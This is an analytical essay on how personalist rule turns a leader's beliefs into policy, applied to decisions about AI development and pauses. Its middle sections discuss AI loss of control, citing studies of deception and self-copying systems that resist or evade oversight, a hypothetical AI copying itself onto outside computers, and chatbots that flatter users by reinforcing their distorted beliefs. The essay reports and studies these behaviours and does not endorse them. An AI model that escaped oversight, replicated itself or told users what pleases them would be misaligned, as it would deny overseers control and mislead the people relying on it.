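# Personalist leadership and top-down error in high-stakes technology decisions

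## Personalist rule and how one person's belief becomes policy

Personalist rule is a form of government in which one leader, or a very small circle around that leader, makes decisions that no other body can overrule. Mobutu Sese Seko's Zaire, Saddam Hussein's Iraq and Rafael Trujillo's Dominican Republic are standard examples. Governments often have to decide whether to fund, release or ban a new technology before anyone knows how it will turn out. Under personalist rule, a leader can turn a mistaken belief into national policy without having to persuade colleagues who may not share it. The same problem now arises with artificial intelligence (AI), where some researchers fear an irreversible mistake.

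### Personalist rule and autocracy

The political scientists Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025) distinguish personalist rule from harsh autocracy in *The Personalist Penalty*. The Soviet Union after Stalin and China after Mao were "hard" autocracies, with no real electoral competition, but power in both was relatively institutionalised, exercised through party bodies and offices as well as by the man at the top. Turkey under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, especially after the failed coup of 2016, and Venezuela under Hugo Chávez combined autocracy with some features of democracy, yet both leaders held power very tightly. Whether anyone inside a government can refuse the leader is therefore a separate question from whether the public can remove that government.

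Insiders' ability to check a leader can change while the regime stays the same. Checks grew in the Soviet Union after Stalin and in China after Mao, but Blattman and colleagues write that Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping have since stripped them away in Russia and China. Scholars also disagree about how to measure personalism, and their measures conflict even over Mao's own years in power.

An autocracy is institutionalised when a party, army, legislature or set of rules binds its leader. Having a party or a parliament is not enough. Meng's *Constraining Dictatorship* compares two African states that looked alike after independence, Julius Nyerere's Tanzania and Ahmed Sékou Touré's Guinea. Each had a single ruling party, a national assembly that met on schedule and regular elections. But Tanzania's constitution came to limit presidents to two terms and make the vice-president the successor,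 and senior party figures held the main cabinet posts. Guinea's constitution set no term limit and no clear order of succession. Touré left the posts of prime minister and defence minister empty for more than half his time in office, and his defence ministers lasted less than three years on average. The assembly's only formal role was to endorse his laws and budgets. Nyerere retired after the 1985 elections and his party stayed in power. Touré died in 1984, and before anyone had settled the succession, the army took over, disbanded the party and abolished the constitution.

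Meng's comparison is about whether a regime outlives its founder, so it is not evidence that Tanzania chose better policies. It does help identify what constrains a leader. Between 1946 and 2008, autocratic leaders had a ruling party 87 per cent of the time and a legislature 85 per cent of the time, so both are too common to distinguish constrained leaders from unconstrained ones. Meng argues that the rules that matter are those that "tie the leader's hands by empowering other elites". A vice-president or defence minister who keeps the post gains resources and followers, so other elites can rally around that person to enforce the rules if the leader breaks a promise.

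Escribà-Folch and Timoneda's *Personalism in Dictatorships* similarly treats personalism as a matter of degree, defined by how far a dictator has escaped "the institutions that can act as veto players" in other dictatorships, chiefly the military high command and the ruling party's executive committee. The signs are that the leader picks the party committee or reduces it to a rubber stamp, gives out offices for personal loyalty, takes personal charge of the security forces, or jails and kills officers without a fair trial. On average, personalism grows fastest in a leader's first years and more slowly after about twenty. A ruler might therefore meet resistance to an idea in the second year and none in the fifteenth. However, the median dictator loses power after about five years, so long-serving rulers are a select group.

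A personalist leader has escaped both veto points and correction mechanisms. A veto point is a person or body whose consent a government needs before it can change a policy. A correction mechanism is a standing arrangement for reversing a leader's mistake without the leader's consent, such as a court, a vote, a term limit or removal by colleagues. Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues in the Soviet leadership removed him in 1964. A correction mechanism can act on a programme already under way, whereas a veto point protects whatever policy is in force, so a committee that could have stopped a foolish programme at the start can later block its repeal.

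### Four steps from belief to outcome

A leader's belief about a technology becomes a national outcome in four steps. The leader forms the belief; officials turn it into orders; officials carry out the orders, often going beyond what the leader asked; and the leader either revises the belief in response to the results or keeps it. Institutions can intervene at each step.

Leaders seldom test claims about crop yields or computer models themselves, so they rely on what others tell them. Blattman and colleagues collect several reasons to expect that lone rulers hear less of the truth. Subordinates who fear reprisal censor themselves, which the economist Ronald Wintrobe called the dictator's dilemma. This self-censorship does more damage when the ruler decides alone or in a small group. Personalist rulers may also prefer loyal subordinates to competent ones, and may be easier for special interests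 to influence. These are theoretical expectations. The paper's own data cover growth, investment, public services and conflict, but not what any ruler was told. If the expectations are right, leaders would get better information from institutions that protect people who report bad news, such as a scientific academy or statistical office whose staff keep their jobs after doing so.

A personalist ruler's belief can become an order almost immediately. Meng quotes Robert Jackson and Carl Rosberg on rulers whose opinions "become laws as they are uttered". In a state with working veto points, a ministry has to draft the measure, someone has to find the money, and a cabinet or party committee has to agree. Any of them can refuse, ask for evidence, or cut a national programme down to a trial in one province. If the belief is wrong, a trial limits the harm to that province and lets the government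 compare the results with those elsewhere.

Officials can magnify a leader's belief as they carry out the orders based on it. If office depends on loyalty, an official gains by showing zeal and risks a career by appearing reluctant, so the safe course is to do more than the order requires. Suppose a leader sets a production target and each of four tiers of government adds a tenth. The village at the bottom receives a target about 1.46 times the original (1.1⁴), though nobody in the chain asked for an increase of nearly half. Mao's Great Leap Forward is the best-known historical case of this kind of escalation. The process is called amplification, in which officials carry out a leader's belief, right or wrong, across an entire state on a larger scale than the evidence for it warrants. Courts, auditors and published limits on what an order permits can hold officials to what the leader actually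 decided. So can local governments with their own budgets and duties, because their officials have something to lose by exceeding the order.

Personalist rule may make policy both volatile and inflexible. According to the Lowy Institute's *The move to one-man rule in China and beyond* (2017), leaders who face few constraints can change their minds on a whim, which makes their policies volatile. Blattman and colleagues, drawing on Vincent and Elinor Ostrom, worry that a single decision-maker may instead be less flexible than a system with several centres of decision. A lone ruler can drop a policy overnight once persuaded that it has failed, but nobody else can drop it until then. Persuading the ruler is hard if the officials who overshot the targets also report the harvest.

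A correction mechanism removes the need to persuade the leader. Some mechanisms are crude. A term limit, for example, removes leaders who were right as well as those who were wrong, and a successor may keep the policy anyway. But having no mechanism is often worse, because a country may have to live with a mistaken policy until the leader dies or is overthrown. Trujillo ruled for 31 years, until his assassination, and Meng finds that 44 per cent of leadership transitions in autocracies between 1946 and 2008 were not peaceful.

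### Loss of control over AI

Loss of control here means that humans can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Definitions differ on whether people could recover from it. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which leaves recovery possible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term only where regaining control would be "extremely costly or impossible". In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) address the disagreement by grading outcomes by how much harm they do and how hard they are to halt. Their lowest grade, deviation, is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with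 difficulty. Strict loss of control is permanent, and their example is human extinction.

Experts disagree about how seriously to take the risk of losing control of AI systems. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, assessed 19 studies of eight relevant properties, including deception and a system's ability to copy itself. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a grade for the strength and direction of the evidence rather than a probability. No study scored highly on whether its results would carry over to real use, and the models date from mid-2025 or earlier. The review covered only active loss of control, in which a system resists or evades oversight. Loss of control can also be passive, when people hand over so many decisions to AI systems that they can no longer oversee them in practice.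 A leader who puts great trust in AI could cause this by ordering ministries to rely on it.

The chance of permanent harm makes a few early decisions especially important. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, severe loss of control requires a system that is capable of undermining human control, a tendency to use that capability, and an opportunity to do so. A decision to train a more powerful model affects the capability and the tendency, and a decision to deploy it creates the opportunity. A pause gives time to gather evidence. Developers keep much of what they know about their systems private, so others hear of a warning sign only if the information is shared. A government that adopts a bad farming method sees a poor harvest and can, if it chooses, change course the next season. After a strict loss of control, the results would come too late for anyone to act on them,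 and the decision-maker's earlier belief would have determined the outcome.

This argument is weaker if control is lost gradually. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* rates gradual emergence as the most likely course and holds that early detection would leave time to intervene. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that control exists at several levels, so losing it at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. If control is lost this way, a government gets many chances to notice trouble, and what matters is whether bad news reaches someone who can act on it. The gradual and sudden accounts are both forecasts, and there is no case of permanent loss to check them against.

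Governments have to make high-stakes technology decisions with little evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may produce useless or harmful policy, while waiting may leave society exposed. The less evidence there is, the more the decision depends on what the decision-maker already believed.

### What a check stops

Does removing checks on a leader mainly let errors through, or does it also let needed action through? Any check that can stop a wrong order can stop a right one as well. Let *p* be the chance that a leader's order is right. Suppose a check stops a share *w* of wrong orders and a share *r* of right ones, that a wrong order does harm *L*, and that a right one does good *G*. The check is worth having when

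(1 − *p*) × *w* × *L* > *p* × *r* × *G*

If a leader's orders are right 70% of the time, and a check stops 80% of the wrong orders and 30% of the right ones, then the check prevents an average harm of 0.24*L* per order and loses an average benefit of 0.21*G*, where *L* is the harm from a wrong order and *G* is the benefit from a right one. When *L* and *G* are equal, the check is only slightly better than no check. If a wrong order is ten times as harmful, the check is clearly worth having (2.4 against 0.21). If instead a right order is ten times as valuable, as it might be in an emergency, the check does far more harm than good (0.24 against 2.1). In this invented example, the value of the check depends heavily on the stakes, even when the leader's judgement and the quality of the check stay the same.

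People who think personalist rule multiplies errors argue that *p* is low, because lone rulers hear too little of the truth, and that *L* is high, because officials inflate whatever the ruler orders. People who think concentrated authority can help in an emergency point to *r* and *G*, because when a dangerous system has to be shut down within days, a committee that takes a month to decide has in effect refused. Others doubt that the leader's freedom makes much difference. They think rivalry with other states, national wealth and the competence of the bureaucracy push almost any leader towards much the same orders, which succeed or fail for much the same reasons whether or not anyone could have refused them.

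## The view that personalist rule multiplies technology errors

People who think personalist rule multiplies errors argue that one person's judgement replaces many people's, and that the ruler picks advisers for loyalty, so they add little judgement of their own. They also argue that nobody can veto the ruler's decision or remove the ruler if it turns out badly.

The economist Daron Acemoglu applied this reasoning to China in October 2022, just after Xi Jinping secured a third term and filled the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top decision-making body, with supporters. In Project Syndicate, he predicted "more and greater blunders" from a leader with unchecked power and "yes-men who will avoid telling him what he needs to hear". He expected no independent expert or Chinese news outlet to speak up either. An Asia Times commentary on Xi calls this "the Bad King problem". It argues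 that a leader may be much better at winning power than at governing, and that in a dictatorship "you're pretty much stuck with whatever the dictator wants to do".

### One judgement in place of many

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz analysed how the arrangement of decision-makers affects the mistakes an organisation makes. They assumed that everyone sometimes accepts bad projects and rejects good ones, and compared two extreme arrangements. In a "hierarchy", a project needs everyone's approval, while in a "polyarchy", one person's approval is enough. Their "hierarchy" has many veto points, so it differs from personalist rule, in which one person has the final say.

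Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, added committees, in which a project passes if at least *k* of *n* members approve it. If each member approves a bad project with probability *p*, and the members judge independently, the chance that it passes is

Σ (from *j* = *k* to *n*) C(*n*, *j*) × *p*^*j* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *j*)

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* members out of *n*. The formula gives these chances that a bad project goes ahead:

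| Who decides | Each judge errs 30% of the time | Each judge errs 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One ruler alone | 30% | 60% |
| Majority of five independent judges | 16% | 68% |
| Three independent judges, all of whom must approve | 2.7% | 22% |
| Three independent judges, any one of whom can approve | 66% | 94% |

If each person independently errs 30% of the time, a majority vote of five errs less often than a single ruler because at least three people have to make the same mistake. If three people each hold a veto, a bad project is approved only 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3), but a good one is approved only 34% of the time, which is a serious drawback if the project is an emergency pause in AI development.

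The last row shows that spreading authority can make errors more likely. Suppose five AI companies can each release a dangerous type of system without anyone else's consent, and each has a 30% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one of them releases it is 83%. So the model supports adding people who can refuse a project, but not people who can launch one on their own.

The number of approvals a project should need depends on the stakes. Sah and Stiglitz's rule is to require the smallest number at which the project is worth doing on average, given how many people approved and how many refused. When judges err 30% of the time, each approval multiplies the odds that a project is good by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, and each refusal divides them by 2.3. If half of all projects are good, three approvals and two refusals leave odds of 2.3 to 1, so a majority of a five-member committee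 is enough as long as the loss from a bad project is less than 2.3 times the gain from a good one. If the loss is ten times the gain, the committee should require four approvals (odds of about 13 to 1), and if it is twenty times the gain, all five (69 to 1). A lone ruler's approval gives odds of only 2.3 to 1, so by this reckoning it cannot justify a project when the possible loss is ten times the possible gain.

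However, rulers could demand more evidence when the stakes are high. The 1988 model rules this out by fixing each judge's error rate. Sah and Stiglitz's 1986 work lets the judges choose how strict to be, and a judge who knows that nobody else will check a project is typically stricter. A sensible ruler should be stricter too, and committee members may relax because they expect a colleague to catch the mistake. But a ruler has to know that the evidence is weak before asking for more, and flattering advisers make that hard.

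Another objection to this view is that some strongmen have succeeded. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, contrasts Lee Kuan Yew's Singapore and Park Chung Hee's South Korea with Idi Amin's Uganda, and compares societies to investment funds. If each fund manager is equally likely to gain or lose 10% in a year, a fund with one manager loses 10% in half of all years. A fund split equally among ten independent managers loses more than 5% in only about one year in eighteen. Both funds have an average return of zero. In Sah's basic model, concentrated authority makes results more extreme but not worse on average.

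The average does get worse if a very bad result causes lasting damage. Sah's example is a country that loses its credit rating and suffers for years, and one bad dictator can do harm that later good rulers cannot quickly repair. Strict loss of control over AI would be the extreme case. The ten managers would offer no protection against it, because a country cannot keep a system within one province once it has escaped human control, so safety would depend on people who can stop the decision.

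Defenders of concentrated authority have long argued that a country with one decision-maker will take more trouble to choose a good one. On the figures above, that ruler would need an error rate of 16%, rather than 30%, to match five ordinary judges voting by majority, and 2.7% to match three vetoes. Sah doubts that careful selection can sustain such accuracy, because candidates learn to pass whatever test is in use and the qualities a country needs change faster than the test does. Personalist rulers also seldom come to power through a test of policy judgement. In China, according to Asia Times, the contest for power rewards backroom manoeuvring and the use of the courts to imprison rivals.

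### Advisers chosen for loyalty

The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin explain why a rational ruler who has the final say may prefer not to take good advice. Gehlbach, who co-wrote *The Personalist Penalty*, credits them with the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies. *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov 2016) presents a later model, in which the dictator's chance of survival depends on the loyalty of the same subordinate who carries out policy.

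Egorov and Sonin (2023), in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, imagine a ruler who cannot tell whether the regime is in danger and appoints an adviser to find out. If it is in danger, the ruler survives only by taking costly precautions. The adviser may secretly favour the opposition and can betray the ruler by saying there is no danger.

A competent adviser is dangerous to a ruler because he knows when betrayal will work. Suppose, using numbers that are not in the paper, that the regime is in danger one time in five. A perfect adviser sees warning signs only when the danger is real. A mediocre one also sees them in half of the safe periods, so when he sees them the danger is real only one time in three. Both earn 1 for loyalty and lose 1 if they betray a ruler who survives. The perfect adviser will betray the ruler for any reward above 1 from the next regime. The mediocre adviser, who will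 probably get caught, needs a reward above 5. The ruler is safer with the mediocre adviser, but takes needless precautions in half of the safe periods.

Repression makes this worse over time. Jailing opponents lowers the chance of a challenge, but it also gives a successful challenger more reason to jail the ruler. A ruler with more to lose replaces competent people with loyal ones, and decisions get worse. Egorov and Sonin therefore expect a dictator's early successes to give way to later mistakes. They acknowledge exceptions such as Francisco Franco, who brought in technocratic reformers in 1957–59, late in his rule. Their reforms laid the foundation for Spain's economic boom.

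In the model, the ruler chooses how good the advice will be, so a state with councils, experts and professional officials can still make a terrible decision. The paper's historical examples are weaker evidence. Egorov and Sonin write that "many, if not most" personalist dictatorships end in a disastrous decision, and list Hitler's attack on the Soviet Union, Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait and others. But they picked these cases because they were disasters, so the list cannot show how often such rulers blunder. It also includes Japan's decision for war in 1941, which a group of military and civilian leaders made. Egorov and Sonin also cite four empirical studies as confirming that the trade-off exists. One of the earlier model's two authors called it a "toy model" in The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), useful for a rough idea but often impractical for precise forecasts.

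The model also differs from technology policy because its adviser reports on threats to the regime, while an engineer reporting on a faulty reactor or an unsafe AI system may have no information that would help a coup. A ruler might therefore tolerate brilliant engineers while choosing mediocre security chiefs. Brilliant AI engineers are less likely to be tolerated than those in most other fields, because the people who understand the most capable systems may also control tools for surveillance and cyberattack, and a nervous ruler has reason to want them loyal.

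### Nobody to refuse and nobody to remove

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that political theory was wrong to start by asking who should rule. Because any ruler may turn out to be bad or incompetent, he wanted institutions that keep such a ruler from doing too much damage, and in particular a way for people to dismiss a government without bloodshed. His argument holds even if voters are unwise, as long as the country can remove a bad government with less harm than a revolution would cause.

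A veto affects how often a government adopts a bad policy, and removal affects how long the policy lasts. If a ruler has a 10% chance each year of giving up a mistaken policy, it will last ten years on average. If a court or party committee has a separate 25% chance each year of ending it, the average falls to about three. With the error rates from the table, a lone ruler produces an average of three years of bad policy for every bad project proposed (0.3 × 10), while a government with a five-member majority and a working correction mechanism produces about half a year (0.16 × 3.1). These chances are invented, but they show why people who hold this view speak of errors multiplying.

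When harm is permanent, the second half of the calculation no longer applies. Removing a leader then helps only if it happens before the harm, for example if colleagues can replace one who keeps ignoring small incidents. Otherwise, preventing the harm depends on whether someone can refuse the decision.

Governments with vetoes and elections also make terrible decisions. Egorov and Sonin cite the 2003 American invasion of Iraq, which rested partly on a drastic underestimate of the costs of the civil war and reconstruction that followed. They reply that the invasion never threatened the stability of the United States as Saddam's and Putin's wars threatened their own regimes. But that reply addresses only the survival of regimes, and the deaths of Iraqis count no less as harm from the error. A better reply is that vetoes reduce the number of bad decisions without preventing all of them. In Iraq's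 case, many of the people who could have objected relied on the same intelligence about weapons, so each extra approval added little protection against error.

Acemoglu cautions against blaming China's troubles only on the wrong person reaching the top, because any leader trying to protect the party's monopoly from a growing middle class might have turned to repression. If so, removing the leader could leave the policy in place.

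### Whether the other judges are independent

The arithmetic in favour of committees depends heavily on members making their mistakes independently. If the other four members of a five-person committee copy the ruler, a bad project passes 30% of the time, the same as if the ruler had decided alone. Two loyalists are enough to produce this result, because with the ruler they form a majority. With one loyalist and three independent members, a bad project passes 22% of the time, so a single loyalist removes more than a third of the committee's advantage.

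People's judgements can lose their independence without any threats. Sah stresses that communication is fallible and can contaminate judgements, so a committee that talks everything over may end up sharing one mistake. He also expects personal bias to matter more with unfamiliar projects, because even experts have few past examples to check themselves against. Career incentives have a similar effect. Acemoglu's research with Jie Zhou and David Yang found that many Chinese academics choose research topics to please the deans and department heads who control their careers. A ruler who consults several such academics may therefore be getting only one dean's opinion.

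Democracies have the same weakness to a lesser degree. Ministers read the same newspapers and, on AI, depend on what a few developers choose to disclose. Suppose each judge wrongly accepts a bad project 30% of the time. One time in five, the same misleading evidence fools everybody, and the judges' remaining errors are independent. A majority of five then accepts a bad project 21% of the time, compared with 16% for a fully independent committee and 30% for one ruler. The argument therefore still holds when judges are only partly independent, but it is weaker.

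The argument faces a more serious difficulty if most judges are wrong more often than not. When each errs 60% of the time, a majority vote of five is wrong 68% of the time, because voting makes the common mistake more likely. This could happen with a new technology if most officials share a false theory of how it works. Vetoes still help, since one sceptic is enough to stop a bad project. If three independent judges must all approve, such a project passes only 22% of the time. The argument is therefore stronger if it relies on the power to refuse rather than on majority voting.

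### Whether a ruler can choose to hear dissent

An autocrat can invite criticism and has reasons to do so. In Egorov and Sonin's model, the ruler is free to appoint the best adviser available, and a ruler with little to fear from losing office may do so. Rulers can also change course on their own. Asia Times describes Xi as "stubborn, but not infinitely stubborn" because he ended zero-Covid and tried to reverse his crackdown on software companies. Though critical, the same commentary places China at the forefront of science and technology, which fits poorly with Acemoglu's expectation in 2022 that political control would hold back Chinese innovation, including in AI.

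Proponents reply that dissent is unreliable when it depends on the ruler's permission. Egorov and Sonin write that relying on someone's private information is "effectively, sharing power", so a frightened ruler has a reason to stop listening just when advice matters most. Lower-level officials may also keep information from reaching the ruler. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China's central government built an online system for reporting disease, but it could not convince local officials that honest reporting was safe. When Li Wenliang, a doctor in Wuhan, warned of a SARS-like illness at the end of 2019, the local authorities punished him and kept telling Beijing that there were no new cases.

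A ruler could protect critics, for instance by giving members of a scientific academy fixed terms and the right to publish their findings. But a ruler who cannot revoke that protection is no longer wholly unconstrained, so taking dissent seriously over a long period means moving towards institutionalised autocracy.

### When an AI system advises the ruler

Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argue in *Spirals of Delusion* that software may mislead a ruler who might hope to get honest information from it because his subordinates flatter him out of fear. They start from the idea that governments, like machine-learning systems, have to learn from feedback. Democratic leaders can learn from elections, protests and a free press when a policy has gone wrong. Autocrats suppress much of this feedback and are left guessing. Machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data and adjusts its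 predictions according to a measure of success, seems to offer them a view of public opinion without the risks of open debate.

The ruler's ideology affects what officials measure, which goal they set for the software and how they read its results. For example, a security service might train a program on arrest records to find likely dissidents. Those records reflect whom the police already suspected, so the program points to more people from the same groups. The police arrest them, and the new arrests seem to confirm that the program was right. Farrell and colleagues accept that the same thing happens in democracies, where police may concentrate on neighbourhoods with high arrest rates, but argue that people there can protest and sometimes win. In an autocracy, the software reproduces the officials' prejudices, and few people outside the government can safely point this out.

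Their Chinese examples fit only part of this theory. Xi long presented his campaign against rural poverty as a success for big data and AI, but later acknowledged that officials had moved villagers into city apartments to meet the targets, and that some of those villagers fell back into poverty. In this case officials gamed the numbers, as they did long before machine learning, and the ruler eventually found out.

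The essay came out in the autumn of 2022, before chatbots became widespread, and deals with systems that make predictions from data. Chatbots may lead a ruler into error more directly, because the ruler can ask one for its opinion. The newsletter Nonrival (2026) summarises a Stanford study of real conversations, which found that chatbots could reinforce users' distorted beliefs without pushing back. The researchers blamed both training that rewards pleasing the user and the chatbots' tendency to make things up. Those were ordinary users, some of them vulnerable, whereas a head of state can also consult intelligence services and ministers. *Computer says, "war"* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) introduces research on AI's part in decisions to go to war, but public evidence that an AI system has misled a particular ruler is scarce, so for now the claim rests on a plausible mechanism and evidence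 about other people.

In Sah and Stiglitz's terms, a chatbot that agrees with the ruler adds no independent judgement, so it cannot lower the ruler's error rate. If ministers all consult the same chatbot before they vote, they can also end up making the same mistakes, and even a committee of independent-minded people may decide more like a single person. This danger applies to democratic cabinets too. The effect on AI policy could be particularly bad, because a ruler who already believes that advanced AI is easy to control could get a fluent argument for that belief from an agreeable chatbot.

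An AI system could give a ruler the bad news that officials are afraid to deliver. This would work only if someone other than the ruler controlled how developers train and test it, and if officials could enter honest figures without being punished. A ruler who can order changes to the system after an unwelcome answer has as much control over it as over a minister.

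## The view that concentrated authority helps in an AI emergency

People who see value in concentrated authority have in mind emergencies in which delay causes the damage, since a ruler who can impose a mistake without anyone's consent can also impose a remedy. Suppose engineers discover that an AI system has copied itself onto computers outside their company. In a government with divided powers, the regulator may have no legal authority to shut those computers down, the company may go to court, and legislators may want hearings first. A ruler who takes the warning seriously can order the computers' electricity cut off that afternoon, and nobody can block the order.

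Amplification might even help in an AI emergency. Officials eager to show zeal would probably enforce a ban on dangerous training more strictly than the ruler asked, and close some borderline laboratories as well. That excess adds a margin of safety if the danger is real, but otherwise it shuts down useful research across the country.

A ruler has to hear a warning before acting on it, and an engineer whose minister has promised the ruler a breakthrough has good reason to keep quiet. So the strongest argument for concentrated authority assumes a ruler who takes AI risk seriously and still receives bad news.

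### How quickly a government can agree to a pause

Suppose a pause in AI development is warranted, and each decision-maker independently has a 70% chance of backing it. A lone ruler would adopt the pause 70% of the time, while three people who can each veto it would adopt it only about 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7).

Delay widens the gap. Suppose each decision-maker has a one-in-ten chance of reaching a decision on any given day, and the pause is useful only if it starts within ten days. These invented figures give the following chances:

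| Who can order the pause | Agrees eventually | Agrees within ten days |
|---|---|---|
| One ruler | 70% | 46% |
| Three offices that must all agree, one after another | 34% | 2% |
| Three offices that must all agree, working at the same time | 34% | 9% |
| Majority of five people, working at the same time | 84% | 42% |
| Any one of three people | 97% | 84% |

The ruler is about nineteen times as likely to act in time as three offices that consider the question in turn. However, a majority of five is almost as fast as the ruler and more likely to agree in the end, because it can go ahead without its slowest and most doubtful members. Letting any one of several people order a halt works better still. Similarly, a nuclear plant operator who sees a dangerous reading can shut down the reactor without asking the company's board. The drawback is false alarms. If each of three people wrongly calls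 for a halt 30% of the time, at least one of them will do so 66% of the time. A country could tolerate that if a halt lasted a day and a panel then reviewed it, but hardly if each one stopped an industry for a year.

Whether checks on authority help in an emergency also depends on what the law allows by default, because checks make the existing course harder to change. If companies may train any model until the government stops them, each extra veto point makes a dangerous project harder to stop. If the law forbids training very large models without a licence, the same veto points protect the public, because a dangerous project needs every office's approval. A divided government could therefore prepare for an emergency by changing the default beforehand, though it would need every office's consent to pass the law.

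The 70% figure for a lone ruler also does not account for differences between rulers. It could mean that seven rulers in ten always back a warranted pause and three never do. Engineers under one of those three could repeat their warning every month and never get a pause.

### Why the argument turns to Xi Jinping's character

In online debates about AI risk, some writers have applied this reasoning to China. Their premise is that Xi Jinping has so much power that he would personally make the key decisions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. This is plausible. A review in the London Review of Books describes him as having personalised power to a degree unseen since Mao's death.

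These writers doubt that outsiders can slow China's progress towards AGI. The measures they can imagine would slow only the United States, leaving China level or ahead. Xi, or a successor he chose, would then decide what to do with the lead. Whether a Western slowdown is wise would depend on whether that leader is reasonably sane and humane.

If he is, they think the outcome could be very good. The Chinese government seems to them more cautious than either the American government or American entrepreneurs, and it might take more care over alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. AGI would also create enough wealth for rivals to share, if their leaders were not too paranoid to do so. They would rather see China and the United States tied for the lead than a wider race, because someone is more likely to misuse AGI if many people have it. But they admit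 they do not know what kind of man Xi is. Published profiles describe him as pragmatic, ruthless and conscientious but contain little about his morals.

This argument combines the danger that Xi loses control of an AI system with the danger that he keeps control and uses it badly. Good character helps mainly with the second danger, because a kind ruler who wrongly believes a system is safe could still lose control of it.

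One objection to this view is that even an absolute ruler has limited time and must delegate. According to this objection, how much Xi delegates will depend on how much he cares about AI, and his understanding of the danger and his present competence matter more than his morals. Supporters of the view answer that nobody who understood AGI's potential would hand the decision to a subordinate, though he might ask subordinates to help him think about it. But if Xi has not grasped what AGI could do, the decision may fall to officials who owe their posts partly to loyalty and have growth targets to meet.

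Another reply is that a competent Chinese ruler follows established principles of statecraft and keeps his temperament out of his decisions. Xi rose through a stable system, unlike leaders who had to build a state from nothing. The Communist Party's response to the idea of a machine more capable than its makers may then matter more than his temperament. The party might filter the idea out and continue to see AI as only a tool for industry. If so, the ruler could act years too late, even if he acted within a day of being convinced.

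Ageing can also change a person's judgement and temperament. Xi was born in 1953, so an accurate portrait of him when he took over the party in 2012 might be a poor guide to his decisions in 2030. The original writers concede that senility or paranoia could make a ruler easier to manipulate. This seems to me the hardest reply to answer, because personalism tends to grow with time in office, so a ruler's judgement may decline when the fewest people can overrule it.

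Outsiders are unlikely to learn what Xi would give up for AI safety. Censorship shapes what the public can learn about him, and a leaked American diplomatic cable that calls him pragmatic and ambitious relies on a single acquaintance. He has spoken about the risks of AI, but speeches are weak evidence of what he would do.

### Many actors who can each make the mistake

Concentrated authority may also help before any emergency begins, by reducing the number of people who can cause one. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analyse situations in which any member of a group can go ahead with a project that affects everyone. If *N* actors each have a probability *p* of wrongly judging a harmful project to be good, and they judge independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

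1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If 20 actors each have an independent 5% chance of recklessly releasing a dangerous AI system, the chance that at least one of them does is 64%, compared with 5% for a single actor.

Nobody in this model has to be selfish or biased. Each actor's estimate of the project's value is the true value plus a random error. If the true value is one standard deviation below zero, each actor has about a 16% chance of thinking the project worthwhile, and with only four actors the chance that at least one goes ahead is about half. The outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate, which is usually too high when there are many actors. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many others could have done the same, and the rabbits later destroyed large areas of farmland.

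Giving the decision to one person removes this tilt towards action, as long as the choice of person has nothing to do with how keen they are on the project. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a group in which only the tallest member may decide. By the same logic, a single ruler over all AI development would be safer than 20 independent companies of similar judgement. Bostrom and colleagues add that such a rule does not protect against the tallest member's own errors and biases.

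That caveat matters for personalist rule. Suppose 19 of the 20 actors each have a 1% chance of a reckless release, and the last has a 50% chance. The overall chance is 59%. If one of the cautious 19 takes control, it drops to 1%, but if the reckless one does, it drops only to 50%. Choosing by height would pick the reckless actor one time in 20. A struggle for power might pick that actor much more often, since people who take big risks are more likely to seize power. The model also leaves out private reasons a ruler may have to release a system, such as military advantage.

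One-man rule in a single country would solve only part of the problem. If China and the United States each had five companies with a 5% chance of releasing a dangerous system, the chance that at least one would do so is 40%. If one equally careful ruler made all the Chinese decisions, the risk would fall only to 26%, because the five American companies could still act. Bostrom and colleagues make the same point about deferring to national laws, which moves the problem from individuals to nations, with the most optimistic nation likely to go first.

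Majority voting is another remedy for the curse, and in the model it comes close to the best possible result. Actors who cannot communicate can demand stronger evidence before they act, because an actor who alone wants to go ahead is probably too optimistic. With four actors, the best rule is to go ahead only if the project's estimated value is at least one standard deviation above zero.

The curse also works in reverse when any one actor can block a good project. Each of the three veto points above has a 30% chance of wrongly refusing the pause, so together they block it 66% of the time. The model therefore supports removing any individual's power to release a system or prevent a pause alone, and a majority vote does this without concentrating authority in one person.

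*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* raises a more general objection, that unilateral action usually does good. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much progress came from dissidents whom most of their contemporaries opposed. They suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, or that the curse may once have offset an excessive respect for authority. Dissent matters for AI safety too. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, acted against the likely wishes of almost everyone with access to them. An engineer who published evidence that a government's AI system was unsafe would be doing the same, and a ruler strong enough to prevent every reckless release could probably prevent that disclosure too.

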